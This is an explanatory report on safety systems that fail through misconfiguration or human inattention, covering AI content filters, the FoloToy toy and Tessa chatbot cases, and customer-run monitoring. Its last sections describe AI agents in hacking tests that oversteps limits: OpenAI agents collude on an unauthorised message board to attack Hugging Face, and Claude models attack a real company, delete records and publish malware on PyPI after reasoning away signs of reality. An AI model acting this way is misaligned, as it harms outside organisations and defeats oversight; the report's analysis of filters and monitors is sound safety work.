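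If this is right, the same safety system helped competent users and harmed incompetent ones. Kahane and Dang's first calculation seemed to support this idea, since run-off-road crashes rose by 54% among drinking drivers and not at all among the others. But that result depended on a small comparison group of drinking drivers, with 272 crashes in cars without anti-lock brakes and 205 in cars with them. That drop would mean that people drank much less when their cars had anti-lock brakes. When Kahane and Dang used one large comparison group for everybody, the rise was 9% for drinking drivers and 2% for the rest. On slippery roads, where the brakes matter most, it was 26% for drinking drivers and 23% for the rest.

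They also pointed out that many drunk drivers who leave the road probably never brake. Their objections weaken the theory but don't refute it, because their data begin in 1995, just as the effect Harless and Hoffer reported was ending. Drinking is also a poor measure of skill with a particular device, since it impairs everything else a driver does.

None of these studies shows that a safety system increased total deaths because its users lacked skill. Early anti-lock brakes come closest, because they may have increased deaths among the people who owned them, but fewer deaths among other people offset this. The evidence is also skewed towards equipment designed for the general public. Cars have to be usable without crew training, and millions of people drive them, so there are enough crashes for statistics. Submarine gas systems need trained crews, but they are hard to study because there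 are few of them, they are rarely needed, and nobody will run a randomised trial that leaves some crews without one.

### What makes a system forgiving

The systems that tolerated poor use did so in different ways. Stability control detects danger and acts without the driver's input. A defibrillator needs someone to fetch it, but it prevents the most dangerous mistake, shocking a heart that doesn't need it. A car seat neither acts on its own nor prevents mistakes, but its protection usually declines gradually as the fit gets worse.

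In all three cases, most mistakes leave people about as well off as they would have been without the system, or better. Anti-lock brakes may have been an exception, because a driver who lifted a foot when the pedal shuddered braked less than one who kept pressing an ordinary pedal. The break-even formula leaves out this kind of harm, so it would understate the risk of misusing these brakes.

Driver-assistance features that steer the car and control its speed can also lead drivers to stop watching the road. In *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) surveyed about 600 American drivers who regularly used one of three such systems. All three require the driver to supervise, but 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable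 treating their cars as self-driving.

The survey recorded drivers' answers and did not measure crashes, and the three groups may have differed in other ways. But a wide gap between products with the same basic limitation suggests that design and marketing affect what people believe they can safely leave to the car. Someone who misunderstands a defibrillator can usually still start CPR, but a driver who has stopped watching the road has lost the protection of their own attention and may not regain it in the second or two before a crash.

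## Can deployers set up AI refusals and filters?

Adding a filter to an AI model can take a few minutes. According to *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, an administrator on Databricks, a platform where companies run models from several developers, picks a type of filter from a menu, chooses whether to check inputs or outputs, and clicks a button. It is harder to know which protections the model already has, how strict to make the new one, and whether a supplier has since changed either. Carmakers, by contrast, decide for drivers how badly a car must skid before stability control acts.

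### The path of a request

A customer might ask a hardware shop's AI assistant, "Which cleaners must I never mix with bleach?" The question is sensible, but it shares most of its words with a request for help making poisonous gas.

If the deployer uses an input filter, a message goes through it first. Google and Microsoft both sell access to AI models, but their default filter settings differ. In Google's Gemini API, deployers can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (messages written to get round a model's restrictions). These filters are all off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Deployers can't switch off the built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

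Microsoft's Azure service looks for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. By default it blocks anything it rates medium or high in severity, according to a help forum answer on Microsoft Learn, *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*. Any customer can change these thresholds, but customers need approval to turn the filters off, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*.

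If the message passes, the model receives it with the shop's written instructions, for example to answer only questions about products and to give the poison hotline's number in an emergency. The deployer has to write these instructions, and without them the assistant behaves like a general chatbot. The model usually follows them, but they don't block anything by themselves, and the model can misread them or gradually stop following them in a long conversation.

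The model may then refuse because of its training. The developer controls this training, and a deployer who dislikes a refusal can do little except change the instructions or the model. Google relies heavily on this training and says it leaves the adjustable filters off because of the model's "inherent safety". Finally, an output filter may check the answer before the customer sees it.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, comes with far fewer safeguards than a hosted one. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, to refuse some requests, but warned that some deployers would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around the models it hosts. A deployer who adds none has only the model's trained refusals and no filter.

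| | Gemini API | Azure | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier fixes | Trained refusals and blocks on the most severe harms | Trained refusals; approval needed to turn filters off | Nothing after the download, since the deployer can retrain the model |
| What the deployer can change | Instructions and five filters | Instructions and filter thresholds | Everything |
| Filters by default | Adjustable ones off | On, at medium | None |

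A company that moved its assistant from Azure to Gemini without checking the settings would lose its adjustable filters and might never notice from everyday conversations.

The defaults also change. Google used to apply "Block some", the middle setting, to every category that a deployer had not set. A guide on Mintlify, a site that hosts software documentation, still gives that as the default, although its sample code uses a Gemini 2.5 model, for which the filters are off by default. A deployer who relied on the guide would believe that a filter was on when it was off. This is a misconfiguration even though the deployer changed no settings. Microsoft has made its jailbreak detection safer by turning it on by default. It was off by default in *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, an earlier version of Microsoft's instructions.

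### Where to set the threshold

A filter usually rates each message, and the deployer chooses the rating at which the filter starts blocking. In this invented example, the hardware shop's filter rates how likely each of seven messages is to be dangerous.

| Message | Intention | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "When do you open on Sunday?" | Harmless | Negligible |
| "Will this drain cleaner kill tree roots?" | Harmless | Low |
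| "Which cleaners must I never mix with bleach?" | Harmless | Medium |
| "Do bug bombs kill everything in the room?" | Harmless | High |
| "My neighbour's dog loves meat. What do you sell that works fast?" | Harmful | Low |
| "What could I put in my flatmate's tea that he wouldn't taste?" | Harmful | Medium |
| "Which products would gas somebody in a locked room?" | Harmful | High |

If the shop blocks only messages rated "high", it stops one of the three harmful messages and one of the four harmless ones, which mentions a bug bomb (an insect spray). Blocking "medium" and above stops two of each. Blocking "low" and above stops all three harmful messages, but also every harmless one except the question about opening hours. No setting separates the two groups because the filter rated some harmless messages above some harmful ones, and only a better filter could fix that.

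Setting names can also mislead. On Azure, a "high" threshold blocks only the most severe content, so an administrator who takes "high" to mean strong protection would choose the weakest of the three levels. Google's labels ("Block few", "Block some" and "Block most") are harder to misread.

But Google's safety filters differ between products. The Gemini API's ratings measure how likely content is to be unsafe, not how bad the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up". Google's *Safety and content filters*, for its business cloud platform, describes a default method that uses both probability and severity. So an administrator who copies "block medium and above" from one service to the other gets a different filter.

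Choosing how strict to make a filter is harder because real traffic contains far more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, 10 of them harmful. A strict filter that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless messages produces about 200 false alarms a day. A looser filter that catches 6 and wrongly blocks 0.5% produces about 50.

The better setting depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a false alarm. If a harmful answer is as bad as 100 false alarms, both settings do more good than harm and the strict one is better. If it is only as bad as 10, the strict filter prevents harm equal to 90 false alarms but causes 200, so the shop would be better off with no filter than with the strict one. The two settings are equally good if a harmful answer is as bad as 50 false alarms. Most AI false alarms are trivial compared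 with the gas release on the Nerpa, but they can be thousands of times more frequent, and some are serious, such as a block on a message from somebody who has swallowed bleach. A working filter can therefore leave a deployer worse off by blocking too much. Choosing the right setting requires knowing the customers and what could go wrong, which the shop may know but the filter's supplier probably doesn't.

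### Why staff loosen a filter

Customers complain to the shop's staff when the assistant blocks a harmless question, but someone who wanted a harmful answer and got it has no reason to report it. If the staff loosen the filter in the example above, they get rid of 150 false alarms a day and let through three more harmful messages, which they may never hear about. The change will look like an improvement to them, as silencing the chart alarms did to many ships' officers.

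Two exchanges on Microsoft's help forum show the kind of advice deployers can get about refusals and filters. In one, a customer's assistant kept refusing legitimate requests. Din (2026) replied that the refusals could come from a built-in layer that the customer can't change, but his first recommendation was to switch off "Prompt Shields", which detect jailbreaks and hostile instructions hidden in documents. If the built-in layer was responsible, following this advice would have removed that protection without stopping the refusals. In the other thread, an answer on Microsoft Learn more cautiously advised trying a custom filter first, and applying for looser filtering only if that failed. These are anecdotes, and neither shows what the customer eventually did.

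Before loosening any safeguard, staff need to know which layer caused the refusal, and some systems report this. The Gemini API returns an error code with the reason for a block, and Databricks names the filter. A refusal the model learned in training normally arrives as an ordinary answer, such as "I can't help with that", and loosening a filter won't change it.

Databricks also has a "Log" mode, in which a filter records its verdicts but blocks nothing. An administrator can run a new filter on real traffic for a week and count its mistakes before enforcing it. This is a sensible way to choose a setting, but the administrator may forget to switch the filter to "Enforce" afterward. The filter would still appear in the list of filters, with only a small icon to show that it isn't blocking.

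Enforcing a filter can also block legitimate requests. If the filter breaks down or takes too long, Databricks blocks the request, so a technical fault doesn't let unchecked requests through. But some filters depend on the access rights of the employee who created the underlying service. If that person lost access to the model, say after changing jobs, the filter would fail and the assistant could stop answering all users.

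### Filters with a written policy

Ready-made categories don't cover everything a company wants to block, so Databricks lets deployers write a policy in plain language. A language model then checks each message against the policy. The model also outputs a confidence level, but Databricks blocks every flagged message, however low the confidence. Deployers have no threshold to adjust and can change the filter's strictness mainly by rewording the policy.

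The wording can matter more than a threshold. Suppose the hardware shop writes, "Block messages about dangerous chemicals." A filter that applied this literally would probably block the harmless questions about bleach, drain cleaner and bug bombs. It might pass the messages about the dog and the flatmate's tea, which don't mention a chemical. A better policy is, "Block messages from people who seem to want to hurt a person or a pet. Do not block questions about using products safely, such as what not to mix." Applied properly, it would sort all seven messages correctly. Writing it takes no programming, but the author has to anticipate the awkward cases.

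Databricks similarly tells deployers to define narrowly what to block, include counterexamples, and put each concern in a separate filter. It claims that examples make decisions more consistent than longer instructions do, but publishes no measurements to support this. It also warns that the filter receives only the latest message, so an exception for customers who have said they are pest controllers would not work if they said so two messages earlier. Such a filter also cannot recognise a conversation that becomes dangerous gradually; detecting that requires monitoring.

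Independent tests that change only the wording of a policy are scarce. In the nearest evidence, Eiras and colleagues (2025) tested several AI models that judge whether text is safe. Changing the style of the text raised a judge's miss rate for harmful content by up to 24 percentage points. Because the study didn't vary the policy, it shows only that such judges can be sensitive to phrasing. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight filter that applies a written policy, in October 2025, and acknowledged that filters trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can perform better. A small deployer is unlikely to have that many examples, so a written policy may be its best option even if the results are uneven.

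### The FoloToy bear

In November 2025, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published tests of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, performed worst. It told testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it also explained sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself.

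The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could select other models on a website. This matters for diagnosing the failures, because GPT-4o produced the advice on finding knives and the sexual content, while a model from the French company Mistral explained step by step how to light a match. Kumma had no setting for the child's age. The testers pressed the bear persistently in some conversations, and Murray and colleagues thought a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way.

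The model was part of the cause. When testers raised a mature topic early on, Kumma tended to give a little information and change the subject, but it stopped doing this in longer conversations. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. OpenAI also did not allow children under 13 to use its models, so FoloToy had put a model with a published weakness into a product OpenAI had not intended it for.

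FoloToy's own safeguards were also inadequate, although the public evidence doesn't show exactly how. OpenAI told PIRG that it offers companies tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers have to use them, or whether they do. According to Malwarebytes' *AI teddy bear for kids responds with sexual content* (2025), it is unclear whether the bear's safeguards were missing or had failed. FoloToy told PIRG that it relied on its own filters, according to the Particle.news digest *Expanded Tests Find AI Toys Deliver Sexual Content, Dangerous Instructions*. If so, the filters were too loose or badly designed, because an output filter doesn't need the whole conversation to recognise an explicit answer.

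Comparing Kumma with other toys suggests that the deployer's choices made a difference. PIRG also fully tested Curio's Grok and the robot Miko 3. Both seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's technology, as Kumma did, but they deflected most of the dangerous questions. Miko 3 retained almost nothing between messages, so a conversation had little chance to escalate. The comparison is weak evidence, because the toys may have used different models and their answers varied between attempts.

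After OpenAI suspended FoloToy, FoloToy took its toys off sale. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that sales resumed after a safety review of about a week. FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation, but it had also started offering newer OpenAI models, and Landymore thought this switch accounted for most of the overhaul. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. Since FoloToy changed the filters and the models at about the same time, the improvement doesn't show which had been the main problem. Futurism reports that OpenAI later said FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy continued to claim that it used GPT-5.1.

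Futurism also describes a March 2026 PIRG test of how easily anyone can become a deployer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

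### Tessa

The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa had failed in a different way two years earlier. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, designed it to deliver a prevention programme using replies that people had written in advance. In a trial of 700 women published in 2022, those who used the chatbot became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered Tessa to the public, and the company Cass ran the software.

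In late May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell published weight-loss advice that the chatbot Tessa had given her, which included eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. That could be dangerous for somebody with an eating disorder. NEDA, which was about to close its human-staffed helpline, took Tessa offline.

NPR reported both sides' explanations that June. Cass's chief executive said that a system upgrade the year before had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that she would not have approved it. Both statements could be true, since a contract can permit an upgrade that the customer never notices.

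On this evidence, the immediate cause was a supplier's change. The original Tessa needed no filter against diet advice because it could give only the replies its designers had written. The upgrade removed that limit, so the trial's good results no longer applied to the chatbot people were using. NEDA still believed the chatbot was limited to scripted replies, which makes this a misconfiguration even if nobody at the charity had changed a setting.

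A standard filter might not have helped, because advice to count calories is ordinary on a fitness website and isn't hateful, violent or sexual. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that general filters miss harm that depends on context. They work for an AI-governance company, so they have an interest in saying this, but Tessa fits their argument. NEDA would have needed a written policy against weight-loss advice, and its staff were well placed to write one. They could also have asked Tessa every week how to lose weight, a test that takes a minute and doesn't depend on the supplier announcing its upgrades.

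### How often do deployers get it wrong?

No public survey or audit seems to measure how often deployers misconfigure AI filters. The toy studies measure the toys' outputs. Common Sense Media, for example, tested three AI toys and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children. Such outputs could result from a loose setting, a missing filter or a model that ignored good instructions. Three toys also can't represent the thousands of banks, shops and clinics that use AI models.

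Google and Microsoft could provide part of the answer, since they presumably know how many customers have changed or switched off their filters. But a filter that is off isn't necessarily misconfigured. A company that writes dialogue for violent video games may want it off, and Google gives this as a legitimate reason to allow more dangerous content. A useful survey would have to compare each deployer's actual settings with what the deployer believes they are, as the American car-seat survey did with drivers.

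## Can deployers act on the alerts of AI monitoring?

Monitoring is useful only if somebody understands the alert and acts on it, whereas a filter can block a message without anyone's help. Anthropic now gives this job to some of its business customers, whose staff have to judge whether a series of ordinary-looking requests together form an attack.

### What a check on one request misses

Suppose a thief steals the access key that a bank analyst uses for an AI model. The analyst sends about 40 requests a day for help with code, and the thief sends another 40 at three in the morning. No single request looks odd. Someone who saw all 80 together could notice the hours and call the analyst, but a program that reads each request and immediately discards it can't compare them.

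Other kinds of misuse can also be detected only from a pattern of activity. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of people who send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get through. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. The software needs access to both the user's order and the agent's later actions to detect this.

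Many business customers had a zero data retention arrangement, under which the developer discards prompts and responses after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days. By default, none of its employees could read them. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log recorded each time they did.

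This is a good argument for keeping records, but it doesn't explain why they should be kept for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued only for "a meaningful period of time". An attacker who spread the work over three months might still escape detection, while a longer period would leave more sensitive data at risk of theft.

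Many regulated companies accepted the argument but still couldn't use the models, because letting Anthropic hold their records meant notifying their customers and rewriting contracts. Anthropic had expected trouble, and Metz quotes a company report that called the policy a real risk to the business. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement and restored zero retention on two of the models for eligible customers until the replacement was ready. For about 12 weeks, those customers presumably had only request-by-request checks. Anthropic must have thought that the risk from these companies was tolerable, or that the commercial cost of refusing them was too high.

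### From a stored conversation to a Safety Case

The replacement is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and Anthropic opened it as a public beta on 23 November. It works in six steps:

1. A company applies, and Anthropic decides whether it is eligible. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns applicants that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access.
2. The company's engineers provide storage in an Amazon or Google cloud account and set up the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.
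3. As people use the model, the system writes encrypted records into that storage and deletes its temporary copies. The records can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompts and responses, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).
4. Software scans the records for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended.
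5. When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged conversations.
6. The company's security staff review those conversations and report back to Anthropic.

A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, according to Help Net Security, so the reviewer has to find the conversations some other way. Exame reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the company's own staff can't read directly. Yet Abdullahi says the staff review the flagged transcripts. Presumably they match the ID numbers to the company's own logs or have a tool for opening the records. If they rely on the logs, a company that keeps none couldn't investigate the warnings it receives.

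Press accounts also leave the timing unclear. Metz reports "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of records. Anthropic mentioned a "rolling window" of traffic in its September announcement but did not give its length. The timing matters because a company might interrupt an attack if it gets an alert within minutes, but can only limit the damage if the alert arrives the next day.

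Anthropic gets its own alert, with some data about the monitoring but without the conversations. Under its older zero-retention terms, Anthropic already kept the results of its safety classifiers so that it could enforce its usage policy. However, in *API and data retention*, Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even when a customer has zero retention. This seems to conflict with its promise to keep no copies under EFS, so a law firm should ask which rule applies before signing up.

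The September announcement sets no deadline for reviewing an alert and describes no penalty for ignoring one. Anthropic wrote only that the customer's people "take it from there". If nobody reads a Safety Case, the filters that check individual requests still work, but they have already passed the requests in question, so the attack may continue. Anthropic may also be unable to tell whether a customer who doesn't respond has dismissed the alert or never opened it.

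### Mistakes in setting up the monitoring

Some set-up mistakes can't go unnoticed for long. If a company tries to use the model Fable 5 without the required data retention, Anthropic's system returns an error instead of an answer.

Other mistakes produce no error message. Zero retention doesn't cover every feature, and in most cases nothing blocks a request that uses an uncovered one. If a programmer uploads a document through Anthropic's file service or lets the model run code on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic keeps that data under its ordinary rules. Newer versions of its web search tool are also not covered unless the programmer changes a setting. This is a misconfiguration because the company believes Anthropic is keeping nothing.

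Anthropic could block more of these requests. For customers who handle medical records under its arrangement for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, most requests that use an uncovered feature already fail with an error. Under EFS, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and doesn't run agent sessions on its own service, but it leaves customers to avoid most other uncovered features themselves.

Setting up encryption keys takes more expertise. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* takes an administrator through more than a dozen steps in two companies' control panels, including writing a policy that determines who can use the key. The guide gives general instructions for customers' own keys, and EFS storage needs further work. The administrator must copy the identity of Anthropic's software from the published page, never from an email or chat message, presumably because an impostor could otherwise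 get access to the key.

An administrator can also grant too much access by accident. In its June 2026 instructions, Anthropic warned that entering its account number in Amazon's set-up wizard would give Anthropic's whole account broader powers than it needed, and that the key would still pass verification. An administrator could easily have taken the successful check as proof that the key was secure, when it showed only that the key worked. Anthropic now tells administrators to leave that field empty.

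Each verification also adds four "access denied" errors to the company's audit log. Anthropic says these are expected and customers can filter them out. That is reasonable, but an intruder trying to use the key might cause the same kind of error, and a filter that is too broad would hide both. Customers can also have Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do the set-up. This helps somebody who doesn't know how to write a key policy, but that person probably can't tell whether the agent's policy is good.

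Mistakes with encryption keys can also do direct harm. In June 2026, OpenAI told customers that if changes to their own key made a workspace inaccessible, they would have to create a new workspace, because updating the key would not recover the data. The warning applies to OpenAI's workspaces and not to its monitoring, but it shows that a company that holds its own keys takes on the risk of losing its data.

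It is unclear whether the model would keep answering requests if EFS storage later stopped working, for example because someone cleaning up the cloud account removed a permission. If it refused all requests, a minor mistake could halt work across the company, but if it kept answering, the company might not know it had lost this monitoring. It is worth testing this before anyone relies on the alerts, by removing the permission in a trial workspace and sending a request.

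### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a rival system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It also looks for patterns across related conversations without letting the developer's staff read them. It is for business customers with zero data retention and doesn't cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

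| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations stay | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case without the text of the conversations | The full alert |
| What the developer receives | An alert and monitoring data | The type of activity and its severity |
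| Who investigates | The customer's staff, who report back | The customer's staff, who may share content with OpenAI |
| State | Public beta since 23 November 2026 | In testing with early customers in August 2026 |

OpenAI was more explicit than Anthropic, saying it would use the signal to decide whether to take action against the account. This gives some protection if the customer's staff ignore or don't understand an alert, or if the person who reads the alerts is the one misusing the model.

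But OpenAI would have to decide whether to suspend an account without seeing the conversation. Suppose a hospital's researchers ask legitimate questions about a dangerous virus, and the software classifies them as a severe biological risk. If OpenAI suspends the account, the hospital has to investigate the alert and may have to show OpenAI the conversations it wanted to keep private. The suspension would be a harmful activation, and a hospital without skilled security staff would take longer to get it reversed.

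OpenAI planned to begin a wider release and publish a technical paper in September 2026, but it is unclear whether it did either. Metz mentions neither in his late November article, but reports that OpenAI was testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models were processing them.

### A thousand alerts to find nine

Reviewers' workload depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose a large company has a million AI sessions a month, ten of them harmful, and its monitoring software flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms a month and nine correct alerts. These numbers are invented, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's preview gives a real false-alarm rate.

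The software would flag nine harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 168 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job. A reviewer who worked 21 days a month would check about 48 flags a day, and roughly 112 flags for each harmful session found.

A reviewer in that position has a strong reason to hurry. Spending two minutes on each flag cuts the work to about 34 hours. If the reviewer then recognises only three of the nine harmful sessions the software flagged, the company catches three out of ten, even though the software works as well as before. Alarm fatigue, familiar from hospitals, could have the same effect.

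Reducing false alarms helps the reviewer more than working faster. If the software flagged only 0.01% of harmless sessions, the reviewer would have about 109 flags a month, and one in 12 would be real. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 18 hours. But the customer can't reduce the false alarms, because the developer, Anthropic, runs the detection software. Anthropic can't read the conversations, so it presumably depends on customers' reports to learn which alerts were wrong. A reviewer who hastily marked real attacks as false alarms would also mislead Anthropic.

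Real workloads could be lighter, because a Safety Case can list several conversations, so 50 suspicious sessions might produce a single case. But such a case could take much longer than ten minutes to understand, since the reviewer has to work out how the sessions fit together.

A small firm, by contrast, would get too little practice with real attacks. With 10,000 sessions a month and the same rates, it would get about ten flags a month and spend less than two hours on them, but only about one flag every 11 months would be real. The person who reads them, perhaps an office manager with other duties, would have good reason to expect each new flag to be a false alarm. This is Bainbridge's problem of rare demands, and reducing the number of false alarms would not give the office manager any more practice with real ones.

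Alerts can also arrive when nobody is working. Reviewing them takes 168 hours a month in the large company, but a month has about 730 hours, and an attack can come at any time. A company needs about five people to keep someone on duty around the clock, however few alerts there are. Most small firms can't afford that, so an alert on a Friday night would probably wait until Monday.

### People who approve nearly everything

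Coding agents provide some evidence about how people respond to frequent requests for a decision. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands that could do damage. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. It gave this as a reason for letting software make many of the decisions, because people who keep clicking "approve" may stop reading what they approve, a problem often called **approval fatigue**.

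A high approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. If 5% of requests were bad, a user who made no mistakes would still approve 95%. To measure fatigue, a researcher would need to know how many bad requests users approved and whether they approved more of them as the day went on.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, found that new users let Claude Code work without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have found it more useful to watch the work and step in when something looked wrong than to approve each action.

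Reviewers of monitoring alerts can't easily do what programmers do when they interrupt Claude Code. The programmers know the task and see the agent's work as it happens, while a security reviewer often starts hours after the event with an ID number and a type of harm, and may know nothing about the project.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Expert staff can also miss what is happening. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when a large group of its agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

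METR, a non-profit organisation that studies the capabilities of AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Even a few messages between these agents would have been a sign that something was wrong.

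A monitor may have missed these signs, or a person may have missed the monitor's alert, and the dates alone don't show which. The setting probably made both more likely, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that would look alarming anywhere else. A reviewer can't treat signs of an attack as unusual there, and has to check whether the target is inside the test.

OpenAI has far more expertise than most deployers and had access to its own agents' records, so the incident is a warning against assuming that a trained person with the right data will notice an attack. It doesn't show that deployers would do worse in their own companies, where any hacking would stand out much more than it does in a hacking test.

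### Banks with security teams, and everyone else

Customers have an advantage over the developer because they know their own business. A bank can call the analyst whose key was active at three in the morning, while Anthropic would see only an account number. The bank also knows whether a team that keeps asking about software weaknesses is employed to find them. A moderately skilled reviewer with this knowledge might clear false alarms faster than an expert at Anthropic.

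The developer's reviewers get more practice than a deployer's because they can see attacks on many companies and learn what the attacks have in common, while a single bank may see very few. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated parts of the attack to others. A reviewer at any one of those organisations would probably have seen only a small part of it.

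The companies that helped design EFS were well prepared to act on its alerts. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The investment firm Bridgewater, the software company Salesforce and the payments company Stripe tested EFS privately. Large banks already watch their employees for signs of theft or fraud and employ staff to investigate alerts. Help Net Security rightly describes the companies' feedback as coming from "a self-selected group of large buyers".

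Even for these companies, there is no public evidence yet of how well the reviews work. The customers Anthropic quotes mostly praise the control EFS gives them over their data. None reports how many Safety Cases it received, how many were false alarms or how long the staff took to respond.

One deployer says the safeguards let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. That is the product's purpose, but it also creates more occasions when an attack could do serious damage. The company can use AI in these areas because its data stays in its own storage, but its protection against slow attacks depends on how well its staff read the alerts. If it handles the storage properly but neglects the alerts, it could face more risk than when it kept AI out of those areas.

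The smallest firms may avoid this problem. The 30-day rule changed nothing for companies that had never arranged zero retention, and Anthropic's approved reviewers can still look at their flagged conversations. The most exposed companies are probably mid-sized ones, such as a regional law firm or a chain of clinics, which have strict duties of confidentiality but no security department. EFS might suit their lawyers, but they may have nobody who can interpret a Safety Case. Anthropic offers customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately, so such a firm may be able to hold its own keys and keep Anthropic's reviewers, if its duties allow it.

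## What happened when AI safety tests were set up wrongly?

In 2026, models from four AI developers broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Irregular, a specialist firm, had built all of the tests and mistakenly left an internet connection open. Such tests are safety systems, so these were cases of a safety system causing harm, as when a safety test caused the Chernobyl accident.

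### How a capture-the-flag test works

In a **capture-the-flag** test, the tester builds a mock computer network, hides a secret (the flag) on one of its machines, and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The model can use any method. The network usually includes realistic details, such as a company name and documents for its staff, because breaking into an obviously fake one would prove little.

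When developers test a model's hacking ability, they switch off the filters and monitoring that normally surround it, because a filter that blocked every attack would hide that ability. The models in Anthropic's tests still had their safety training, but the isolation of the mock network was the main protection left for people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing this way is safe only if the isolation works.

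### The break-ins

Anthropic began checking its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day it had found three incidents across six runs, affecting three organisations. In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and had not limited where it could look for the flag.

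In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target. The target shared its name with a real company's website, so the model attacked that company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to a longer assessment that Anthropic (2026) published in September, the model also deleted records. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

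Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the mock network that told the fictional company's staff to install software that did not exist. It published a malicious program under that name on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. To get the email address it needed to register there, it at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems ran the program in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new software to inspect it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that firm's database.

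Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation and explained away later evidence that it wasn't. For example, when the security firms' scanners installed the program, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.
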